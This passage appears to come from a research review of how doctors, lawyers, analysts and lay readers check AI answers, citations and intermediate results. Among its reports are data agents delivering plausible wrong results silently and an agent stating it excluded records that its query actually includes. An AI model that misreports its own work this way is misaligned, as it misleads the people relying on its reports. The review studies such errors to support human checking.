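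A reader can discover a mismatch only by looking at the source, and few people follow links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in its answers. Hovering over a citation revealed its web address, but participants who saw citations did this for only 9.8% of answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users clicked on about 12% of references, the highest rate of any system in the study.

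Citations raised trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, although random citations raised it less than relevant ones. This effect may not hold generally. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) was an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Source icons below the answer did not significantly raise trust or perceived accuracy compared with no icons. Neither experiment measured whether people acted on the answers.

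People look at evidence far more often when it is next to the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open two source documents in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that used external links, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them.

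Explanations reduced this checking. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty opened all the documents more often (83%) than those who also saw a written explanation (55% to 57%). But participants used wrong verdicts about as often without an explanation (36% of the time) as with either of two kinds of explanation (32% and 39%). Reading less did not measurably harm their decisions, perhaps because most of them still opened at least one document.

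### Physicians who judged the citations

Chanda and colleagues studied what happens when professionals do read the source passages. Their retrieval agent, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches up to twice more if not. It then answers and lists the passages it used.

The 46 physicians, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. For each question they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and its passages, and rated whether each passage supported that answer. They could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

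The overall rates of adopting correct advice (RAIR) and resisting wrong advice (RSR) were both about 64%, but they varied widely with the physicians' ratings.

| | Physician judged that a citation supported the advice | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

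Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support for wrong advice, compared with 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support for it.

Apparent support was a real but imperfect sign that CORA was right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support, and on 65.8% of the rest. That works out to 24 wrong answers, 11 of which appeared to have support. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

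Physicians seem to have treated missing support as a stronger reason to reject CORA's advice than it was. The right-hand column of the table covers 75 disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, and CORA was right in 50 of them. Physicians mostly kept their own answers, of which 23 were right and 33 were wrong. This helps explain why physicians with CORA's help did worse than CORA alone, which was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions (calculated from the published counts).

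Wrong advice accounts for only 17 of the 23 abandoned answers. In the other six cases, physicians dropped a right answer even though CORA had given the same one. They may have doubted it because the citations were unconvincing, or they may have made a mistake.

### What the study can show about cause

Chanda and colleagues write that citations "created an important asymmetry" in how physicians responded to advice. The table is consistent with that but would look much the same if citations had no influence.

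A physician's confidence may determine both how they rate the passages and whether they switch answers. A physician who is unsure of their first answer and finds CORA's answer convincing in itself may read the passages generously, rate them as supportive and switch, while one who is certain that CORA is wrong may read the same passages strictly, rate them as unsupportive and keep their answer. The researchers told participants to judge support independently of whether they thought the answer was right, and repeated this instruction with every rating. That may have weakened the effect, but the physicians had already seen CORA's answer when they rated its sources.

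Wrong answers with plausible sources may also have come up mainly on hard questions, where a physician's correct first answer was closer to a guess and easier to give up.

The samples for wrong advice are also small. The 95% confidence interval for resistance is 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

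The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. The 92.0% describes physicians who read the citations and found them inadequate, and those poor citations may have made them more suspicious than having none would have. Without citations, physicians might have resisted wrong advice more or less often than the overall 64.6%. The same limitation applies to the rise in accuracy, which could have come from CORA's answers alone or partly from a second look at the question.

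The study shows that physicians' judgement of the sources predicted whether they would defer, but that this judgement failed to expose many wrong answers. The conditions favoured careful reading, because every physician had to rate every passage and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. In a clinic, physicians may never open the passages.

To establish cause, researchers would have to vary the answers and the evidence separately, as Chanda and colleagues propose. Physicians would see right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only share its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. If physicians accepted more wrong answers with passages that only share the topic than with no passages, researchers could attribute the increase to the passages.

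### Document, passages or explanation

Irons and colleagues randomly assigned different kinds of evidence to 162 members of the public, who were recruited online and split into three groups of 54. Each person checked 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation research. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

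One group could open the full article as a PDF. A second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the question and answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model, but not the article.

| | Full document | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
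| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The calculated rates follow from accuracy and acceptance. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *d* is the share of wrong answers they detected, then

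accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting one from the other gives d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6. For the explanation group, d is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 41%.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the explanation group detected significantly fewer errors than either of the others. Passages cut the time needed by more than a quarter compared with the full document, apparently without reducing error detection, but they led people to reject more correct answers.

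Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide with a more reliable AI. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at 92%, even though it would still have missed about six in ten errors. The document group would have reached 89% and the passage group 84%.

### Why passages exposed more errors

A passage comes from the source, so it stays the same whether the AI's answer is right or wrong. If the answer places the study in Alberta and the passage mentions Scotland, the reader sees the contradiction. The experiment's explanations depended on the answer, because the researchers gave the model each answer, right or wrong, and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". When the answer was wrong, the explanation sometimes included an objection, but otherwise the reader saw an argument for a false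 claim and had no article to check it against.

Irons and colleagues add that passages automate only the search for information, while explanations also recommend a decision, which encourages automation bias. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in data analysis, people tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate when a citation showed them the analytic steps and results than when they saw program code or no explanation.

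However, the comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had asked that AI to argue in the answer's favour. Participants might have been more sceptical if they had known this. Explanations might also have done better if they had argued both for and against the answer, or had appeared alongside the passages. The experiment shows the danger of presenting a one-sided argument as an independent check, but it doesn't show that every explanation hides errors.

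The participants were also lay readers checking articles written for the public. A professional with more knowledge and more at stake might question an explanation they accepted. But the researchers excluded results from people who had barely opened the supporting material, so passages might expose fewer errors in everyday use.

### When the whole document is necessary

The advantage of passages depended on the type of question. For simple answers, such as the location of a study, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the study's main finding, people with the full document were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were somewhat more accurate than those with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). This analysis was exploratory,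 so it needs repeating.

If an answer lists three threats and the source passages mention only two, the reader can't tell whether the third was invented or appears elsewhere in the article. People who were given passages accepted fewer of the complex answers than people who were given the whole article, which suggests that those with passages often treated missing evidence as a sign of error.

Passages help even less when the answer leaves something out. Irons and colleagues chose paragraphs by matching them to the words of the question and the answer. If the article described a fourth threat that the answer omitted, the answer contained no words that would help find it. Similarly, a medical guideline may recommend a drug in one section and rule it out for pregnant patients in another. A passage from the first section would be genuine, relevant and consistent with an answer recommending the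 drug, but a doctor who read only that passage could still make the wrong decision.

Access to the whole document solves this only if the reader finds the relevant passage, which is much harder in a long guideline or contract than in the short articles used in the experiment.

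## How lawyers check AI work

Omissions matter especially in legal research, because a single judgment the agent leaves out can reverse its conclusion. Before relying on the research, a lawyer has to establish four things about its *authorities*, the judgments, statutes and rules that lawyers cite to support a legal point.

| What the lawyer must establish | Process information that would help |
|---|---|
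| The authority exists | A link to the judgment or rule in a legal database |
| It says what the agent claims | The passage the agent relied on, its page or paragraph number, and the text around it |
| It is still good law | The service the agent used to look for later changes, the date and the result |
| The agent missed nothing contrary | The search terms, databases, courts and dates covered, and the results the agent rejected |

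A lawyer can check the first three for each citation. The last concerns authorities that the answer may omit, so a lawyer can't check it from the citations alone, even if they are all accurate.

### Invented authorities

Lawyers can usually catch an invented authority by looking up its citation. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, has a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

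AI fabrications still reach the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other false material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. A separate UK count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

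Charlotin's quarterly count of cases has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The database can't show an error rate, however, because it leaves out fabrications that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

### Real authorities that don't support the claim

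In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying its citations, and filed a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). A tool that looks up citations can't detect this kind of error, because the cited decisions exist.

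*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models could detect legal citations that don't support the point they are cited for. It took real citations from US court opinions and briefs and replaced either the case or only the page number. Each model saw the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and judged whether the page supported the point. Fourteen model configurations caught at least 93% of the citations changed to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

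The table shows how three of the models performed on court opinions. The last two columns are calculated with Bayes' rule for a hypothetical document in which 10% of citations point to the wrong page.

| Model | Wrong pages flagged | Sound citations flagged | Chance of error if flagged | Chance of error if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 50% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 34% | 5% |
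| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 16% | 6% |

A flag from Claude Opus 4.6 is a good reason to open the case. But a clean result from any of the three models only lowers the chance of error from 10% to between 5% and 7%, so a lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would still miss many errors. When the models missed an error, they had accepted a page on the right topic as support. Asking them to check the page itself caught more errors but also produced more false alarms.

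Verma doesn't claim that these artificial errors match the ones AI systems make in real drafts. A wrong page number also does less harm if the right page is nearby. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with his labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some apparent misses may have been reasonable judgements. Newer models may also do better.

These results support showing lawyers the source text rather than a statement that software has verified the citation. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, passages also exposed more errors than model-written explanations did. Lawyers also need to see the text around the passage, because a genuine sentence may come from a dissent or from a summary of the losing side's argument.

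### Law that has changed

A real authority can support a claim exactly but no longer be the law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues report that the legal research product Lexis+ AI stated that the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* governed abortion regulations, although the US Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A lawyer who opened *Casey* would have found the test there, so reading the opinion alone would not have revealed the error.

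The three legal research products in that study hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those tools date from 2024, but Hicks describes recent research in which even the strongest models still sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

Lawyers check for such changes with a *citator*, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. An agent can report a citator's result, but the lawyer also needs to know how complete the citator's record is. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested four language models that checked whether cited documents were still in force. The models did almost as well as a direct lookup when they had a correct record of which documents had been replaced. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had with only the documents' text, usually without comment.

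This happened even when the record stated only, and truthfully, that it listed no replacement. When the record was labelled unverified or incomplete, three of the four models mostly went back to relying on the texts, and the false alarms that came with doing so returned too. Lawyers may respond differently, but an agent's report should at least distinguish "this citator lists no later decision" from "this case is still good law".

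### What the search covered

Williams argues in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that reviewing an agent's memo can't, even in principle, reveal an authority the agent missed. The lawyer would have to redo the research to find it. One New York judge has called the neglect of controlling decisions from the state's Appellate Division a major problem in AI-generated filings.

A record of the search can narrow that task. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a contrary authority exists, and the agent reports none. If the agent's search would have found such an authority 90% of the time, the chance that one exists falls to

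(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If the agent searched too few courts and would have found the authority only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%. The two searches could produce identical memos, so the lawyer can tell them apart only by seeing what the agent searched.

Each part of the record can expose a different gap:

- *Search terms.* A search for "non-compete" may miss judgments that use only "restrictive covenant".
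- *Databases.* The insurer State Farm's outside counsel admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings. The lawyer who had used the AI platform believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked citations. She was mistaken, as Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, recounts.
- *Courts and dates.* A search limited to federal courts can miss a state decision that binds the judge, and one that ends last year can miss a recent reversal.
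- *Rejected results.* The agent may have found the contrary case and decided that its facts were too different to matter. A lawyer can read the case and disagree, but only if the agent lists it.

A full list of rejected results could run to hundreds of cases, so an agent would need to put the ones it nearly included first. Even a complete record of the search doesn't prove that the agent found every relevant judgment, because the database may lack one or describe it in unexpected words.

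A lawyer interviewed for *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) complained that some public company registers update late, so "you can't tell if missing data means it doesn't exist". An agent that reports "no litigation found" should therefore name the registers it searched and say how current they were.

### The duty to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to understand an AI tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

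Later rules are more specific. New York's courts adopted a policy in March 2026, effective in June, with a model rule that individual judges may apply. As Williams explains, it requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI to review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did so, and they may face sanctions if they didn't. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

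The checks these rules specify are mainly for false material in the document. A lawyer could confirm every citation and still miss the decision that controls the case. The general duty of competence covers that kind of omission.

Williams mainly objects that lawyers lack the evidence to decide how much to verify. To apply the cost-of-checking rule, they need to know how often a tool errs at a given task and how likely a reviewer is to notice, and he finds no body of evidence on either for legal work. One law firm's written policy required its lawyers to check AI output independently, yet a lawyer there filed hallucinated material in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. Williams faults the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task needed. Another possible explanation is that the lawyer ignored it.

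### How lawyers and students check

Han and colleagues interviewed 18 lawyers who work outside the courts, on matters such as company acquisitions, compliance and contract review. All but one had used generative AI. They used it to draft documents, suggest search terms and produce checklists of risks, but they did not trust it to verify facts. Fifteen said that their responsibility for the final document made even small AI errors serious.

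When an AI system cited a regulation, one lawyer would find the official text and compare the two. Participants said this kind of tracing could take longer than doing the work by hand. A direct link to the right paragraph would shorten the search. It would help less when a genuine company disclosure was itself incomplete or misleading, which participants also described as a difficulty. Thirteen of the 18 said that even public information may present a company too favourably, so they compared it with financial statements or third-party records. For this work, an agent would need to show which sources it had compared and where they conflicted.

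The interviews record what lawyers say they do but don't measure how often they do it. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and 13 had two years' experience or less.

A study at the University of Wollongong in Australia suggests that people who intend to check AI output may not keep doing so. Armin Alimardani, who describes the study in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, taught law students to use generative AI responsibly and gave them practical exercises in verifying its output. He then examined the assignments of 28 of the 72 students on the course. Completely fabricated sources were rare, but students more often cited real sources for claims that weren't in them. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas. In the source, that figure applied only to shared taxis combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized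 European city.

One possible explanation is what Alimardani calls *verification drift*, in which users begin cautiously but read so much polished, mostly accurate text that checking comes to seem unnecessary. This fits the effects of fluency described earlier, but the study did not measure students' caution over time. They may also have lacked time, or checked and failed to notice the difference. The 28 were volunteers, and the study had no comparison group without AI, so it is unclear how often students would have misdescribed sources without it.

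Alimardani spent several hours checking each assignment, and he had missed some of the errors on his first reading. A supervising lawyer who reads a junior's AI-assisted memo at normal speed would probably miss such errors too.

Finding an error may restore some caution. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who said they had come across fabricated citations also said they checked more often. This may be because students who check more find more fabrications. But if finding errors does lead people to check more, lawyers could become less careful as agents make fewer errors.

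### A trial of AI-assisted legal work

The main randomised evidence on legal work comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). In the 2025 working paper, 127 law students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota each completed six realistic assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and a complaint analysis. Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that each student did two without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview. Vincent AI is a research tool that retrieves legal sources, and o1-preview is an early OpenAI reasoning model that worked without a legal database.

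LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the working paper's results, compared with no AI:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gains, across tasks with an improvement | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Reduction in time, in five of six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Significant productivity gains | 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 |

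In the version published in 2026, the significant productivity gains ranged from 50% to 130%. Quality improved in four of the six assignments, mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The reasoning model also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, so a supervisor would have received work that was better written but not reliably more correct.

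Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. This is encouraging for retrieval, but the counts are small. If both tools were equally prone to hallucinations and the hallucinations arose independently, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 11 would still occur about 6% of the time.

The counts also depend on both how many errors the tool made and how many the students caught. Three hallucinations would remain if Vincent AI produced three and students caught none, or if it produced 30 and they caught 27. Vincent AI's links to sources may have helped students check, but the tools also differed in their underlying models and in how they prompted them.

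The trial, registered as *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024), randomly assigned access to a tool and measured the finished work. It did not vary what students saw of how a tool had reached its answer, so it can't show which process information helps lawyers. Both tools date from 2024, so the sizes of the gains and the hallucination counts are a poor guide to current agents.

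### What other professions suggest

A brief search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that varied what practising lawyers see of an AI system's process. The closest study, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), asked eight people to check AI answers about four documents, one of them legal. They saw a short selection of source text chosen to account for the answer, passages from an ordinary search, or no source text. Participants said the selected text had the right amount of information 82% of the time, and they often resorted to keyword searches when they had no source text. These results show what participants found useful, but not whether they caught more errors.

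*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, finds at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions and no sign of over-reliance. But a judge can weigh a risk score against other facts about the defendant, whereas a lawyer who reads an AI research memo may have no independent view of the law to weigh it against.

Results from medicine and from lay readers probably apply best to lawyers when they check whether a legal authority supports a claim. Like the radiologists who checked explanations against scans, lawyers have the training to test a specific step, and they usually have the source text. But dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues often gave up right answers when a passage seemed to support wrong advice. Lawyers could make the same mistake, because a legal passage can be just as relevant without settling the question.

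There is much less evidence on search coverage. One participant in the browser-agent studies could not tell whether the agent's search was complete, which illustrates the need for a search record but doesn't show that one would work. A direct test would give practising lawyers the same memo with a controlling case missing, show only half of them the search record, and count how many in each group found the case. It would also need sound memos, to measure how much time lawyers wasted on the record when nothing was missing.

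Lawyers who distrust all AI research would also miss many correct answers. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes a July 2025 test in which AI tools scored 78% to 81% on legal research questions and lawyers scored 69%.

In litigation, unlike in most of these experiments, an opponent has a strong motive to find mistakes. The defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* exposed the false quotations, and in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* the court said it expected all parties to report such errors, as UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* notes. The lawyers whom Han and colleagues interviewed write due diligence reports and opinion letters, which an opponent may never check, so the agent's record of its search may matter more for that work.

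## Intermediate results in analysts' work

An analyst often can't check an agent's total against a source document the way a lawyer can check a claim against a court judgment. The agent calculated the total through a series of operations on data, each using the output of the one before. The evidence for the total is the *intermediate results*, meaning the tables, counts and subtotals those operations produced.

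In an analysis, an early choice can change every later number, whereas an agent that gets one of ten separate questions about a contract wrong may still get the other nine right. Suppose an agent estimates losses on 1,000 loans of equal size, worth €50 million in total, of which 100 have defaulted. It first drops the 150 loans with no recorded income, a common way to handle missing values. Struggling borrowers are less likely to have reported their income, so 40 of the 150 are defaults. The calculated default rate falls from 10% to 7.1% (60 ÷ 850). If the bank loses 40% of the value of each defaulted loan, the estimated loss falls from €2.0 million to €1.4 million, and any reserve based on it is too small. The error is hard to spot in the final table, which has no gaps and whose figures agree with one another.

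In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) call such cases *silent errors*, meaning plausible but wrong results that an agent delivers without any sign of failure. They ran DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks and examined the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking result.

### A join that inflates a total

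A *join* combines two tables by matching the values in a column they share. In this invented example, an analyst asks an agent for sales by region. The company has five orders:

| Order | Customer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | €400 |
| 2 | B | €300 |
| 3 | B | €500 |
| 4 | C | €200 |
| 5 | D | €600 |

A second table gives each customer's region. A and C are in the north, and B and D are in the south. But it lists B twice, once for each of two contacts, so each of B's orders appears twice after the join.

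| | Correct | After the join |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 5 | 7 |
| Sales in the north | €600 | €600 |
| Sales in the south | €1,400 | €2,200 |
| Total sales | €2,000 | €2,800 |

The agent might summarise its work as "I matched each order to its customer's region and added up the order values." That describes the method accurately, but the summary would be the same if the customer table had no duplicate. A report of "5 rows before the join, 7 after" reveals the problem, because adding a region to each order should not create new rows. Nobody could find the duplicates by reading through 50,000 orders, but comparing the two counts would take no longer than it does with 5.

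Suppose that 5% of joins duplicate records by mistake. The row count rises in all of those and in 10% of sound joins, since some joins are meant to add rows. If the count rises, the chance of a mistaken duplication is

(1 × 0.05) ÷ (1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 34%

If the count stays the same, the chance is zero under these assumptions. In practice, two mistakes can cancel out and leave the count unchanged. If customers C and D were missing from the second table, the join would drop their two orders and duplicate B's two, still leaving five rows. The total would also happen to stay at €2,000, although the regional figures would be wrong. The number of *distinct* orders would fall from five to three, so that count is safer to show.

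The same comparison works for filters. In the earlier invoice example, counting the 2025 invoices before and after the agent applied the "paid" filter would have shown that some had disappeared.

A before-and-after count can't reveal data that the agent never loaded. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, describes an agent that left out two required data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which invalidated the rest of its analysis. No later step removed the missing 2,765 records, so only a reader who knew roughly how many records to expect would have noticed that 9,073 was too low.

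### What recorded figures can catch

Yan, Deng and colleagues built RADAR, a system that records row counts, column values and other observations as an agent works, and uses them to check the agent's next operations. One task was to show two top-five rankings side by side. An ordinary agent merged them without a rule for pairing entries, so it matched every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same merge before the agent could run it, and the agent then paired the entries by rank.

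Silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR. Among delivered results, errors in transforming data, such as faulty joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. Errors of scope or selection, such as using the wrong data, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This fits the two examples above, since recorded figures can reveal a faulty join but may look consistent when the agent has chosen the wrong data.

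RADAR also searches for data differently, so the improvement can't all be due to its checks. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, feedback and repairs but kept the rest of the system, silent errors rose to 377. The experiment involved no human reviewers, so it shows that intermediate figures contain information about errors, but not that an analyst would notice it.

A correct final number doesn't guarantee a sound analysis either. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer 100 database questions under three kinds of instruction. It answered 20 to 24 correctly under each, but 11 to 13 of those correct answers came from queries that failed the researchers' checks. A query with a missing filter can give the right answer by luck and the wrong one when the data change. The checks compared each query with a reference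 version, so they may have failed some valid alternatives.

Dutta and Moharir warn that an agent can write in its explanation that it excluded trial accounts when its query includes them. They propose a short structured record of the tables, join column, filters, and the numerator and denominator of any ratio. In their test, the model's answer matched both its query and its stated plan in 82 cases when it first wrote such a record, and in 67 when it first wrote a prose summary. Almost the same number of queries ran in each condition (82 and 83), so the prose seems to have differed from the computation more often. But the structured record hardly improved the queries. With it, 40% passed the checks, compared with 39% when the model wrote the query directly.

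### Checking the procedure and checking the data

An analyst can check what the agent did, or whether the resulting data make sense. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched people do both. The 22 participants worked for a large software company and analysed data as part of their jobs, although ten were programme managers and few had "analyst" or "data scientist" as a title. They judged analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter and could see its explanation, its code, and the original, intermediate and final tables.

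In 41 of the 52 checks that the researchers observed, participants began with the procedure. When they had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed an error, they often focused on the data next (17 of 31 times).

Each approach exposed different mistakes. Two participants saw from the written explanation that the AI had applied its steps in the wrong order. In another task, the AI listed the five top-rated Nivea products but missed those filed under a separate brand, "Nivea Men". The steps looked sensible, but participants found the mistake by looking at the brands in the data.

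Following the AI's procedure could also mislead people. In one analysis, the AI was supposed to count how many different products customers had returned, but it counted returned units instead. A participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, saw that the result matched, and accepted it. The check was circular because the expectation came from the same faulty procedure. An independent estimate, such as a rough count from the original table, could have exposed the error.

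An analyst's independent expectations can be wrong too. One participant noticed that a merged table had a different number of rows than they had worked out in their head, but the analysis behind the table was correct. An agent could reduce such false alarms by explaining why the row count should change, for example because a film has several actors and the merged table needs a row for each.

Gu and colleagues did not measure whether checking the data caught more errors than checking the procedure. Participants also began with a practice task that contained a mistake, to make them vigilant, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at work.

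### A spreadsheet agent that shows each step

Intermediate results are especially hard to follow in spreadsheets because cells display the results of formulas rather than the formulas themselves. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent that divides its work into steps and pauses after each one. At every step, a side panel explains the change and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can check a formula once even if it fills 500 cells.

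PISTA lets users question or correct a step without repeating the whole task. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA recalculates them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

The study of PISTA had 16 participants, 12 graduate students and four financial analytics professionals. Each person did one task with PISTA and another with a version that applied all its changes at once and then summarised them. The tasks involved work such as looking up prices, calculating weighted revenue and removing duplicates, and each had five requirements.

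| | Ordinary agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Average length of a prompt | 27.6 words | 12.9 words |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

The last two differences were statistically significant. Participants also reported significantly more control over the agent and found its changes easier to identify, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

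The evidence on finding errors is much weaker. The two versions differed by about six issues in total across all 16 sessions, and the count includes issues detected by the tool as well as by people. The researchers don't report how many errors each session contained, so a higher count could reflect better detection or more mistakes by the agent. Participants met only about half of the requirements with either version.

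Sabouri and colleagues write that participants caught errors they would have missed if they had reviewed only the finished spreadsheet. The evidence is what participants said in interviews, and one of them also said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas and cell ranges, while 15 used branching. The extra control may therefore have come mainly from being able to pause and change course, and less from the intermediate results themselves. The effects of pausing and changing course depend on when information arrives.

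### Security analysts and phishing emails

The largest experiment with working analysts concerns phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, using screenshots, the email's text and lists of its links. One group of 56 also saw the agent's verdict and could open a short rationale. A control group of 52 saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some by reversing verdicts and substituting plausible rationales.

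| Agent's verdict | Control group's judgements that matched it | Judgements that matched it among analysts who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious, and correct | 65% | 86% |
| Not malicious, but wrong | 17% | 46% |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance, while the last two were significant. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts correctly dismissed more harmless emails, but they missed 46% of the planted attacks, compared with 17% in the control group.

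Whether fewer false alarms justify more missed attacks depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Each analyst saw 20 emails that the agent had marked as not malicious, 19 of them correctly. For each analyst, the agent's output therefore prevented about 4 false alarms (19 × 0.21) and caused about 0.29 extra missed attacks. It did more harm than good if a missed attack was more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm (4 ÷ 0.29).

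Bono concludes that analysts need not review emails the agent classifies as harmless, since they mostly agree with it. But analysts who didn't see the agent's output caught 83% of the planted attacks, so the others may have agreed because they saw that output, not because human review had little to offer.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the verdict. Analysts who saw the agent's output also started with the emails it had flagged, while the control group received theirs in random order. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order without its verdicts, but Bono does not report that group's results for the planted errors. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

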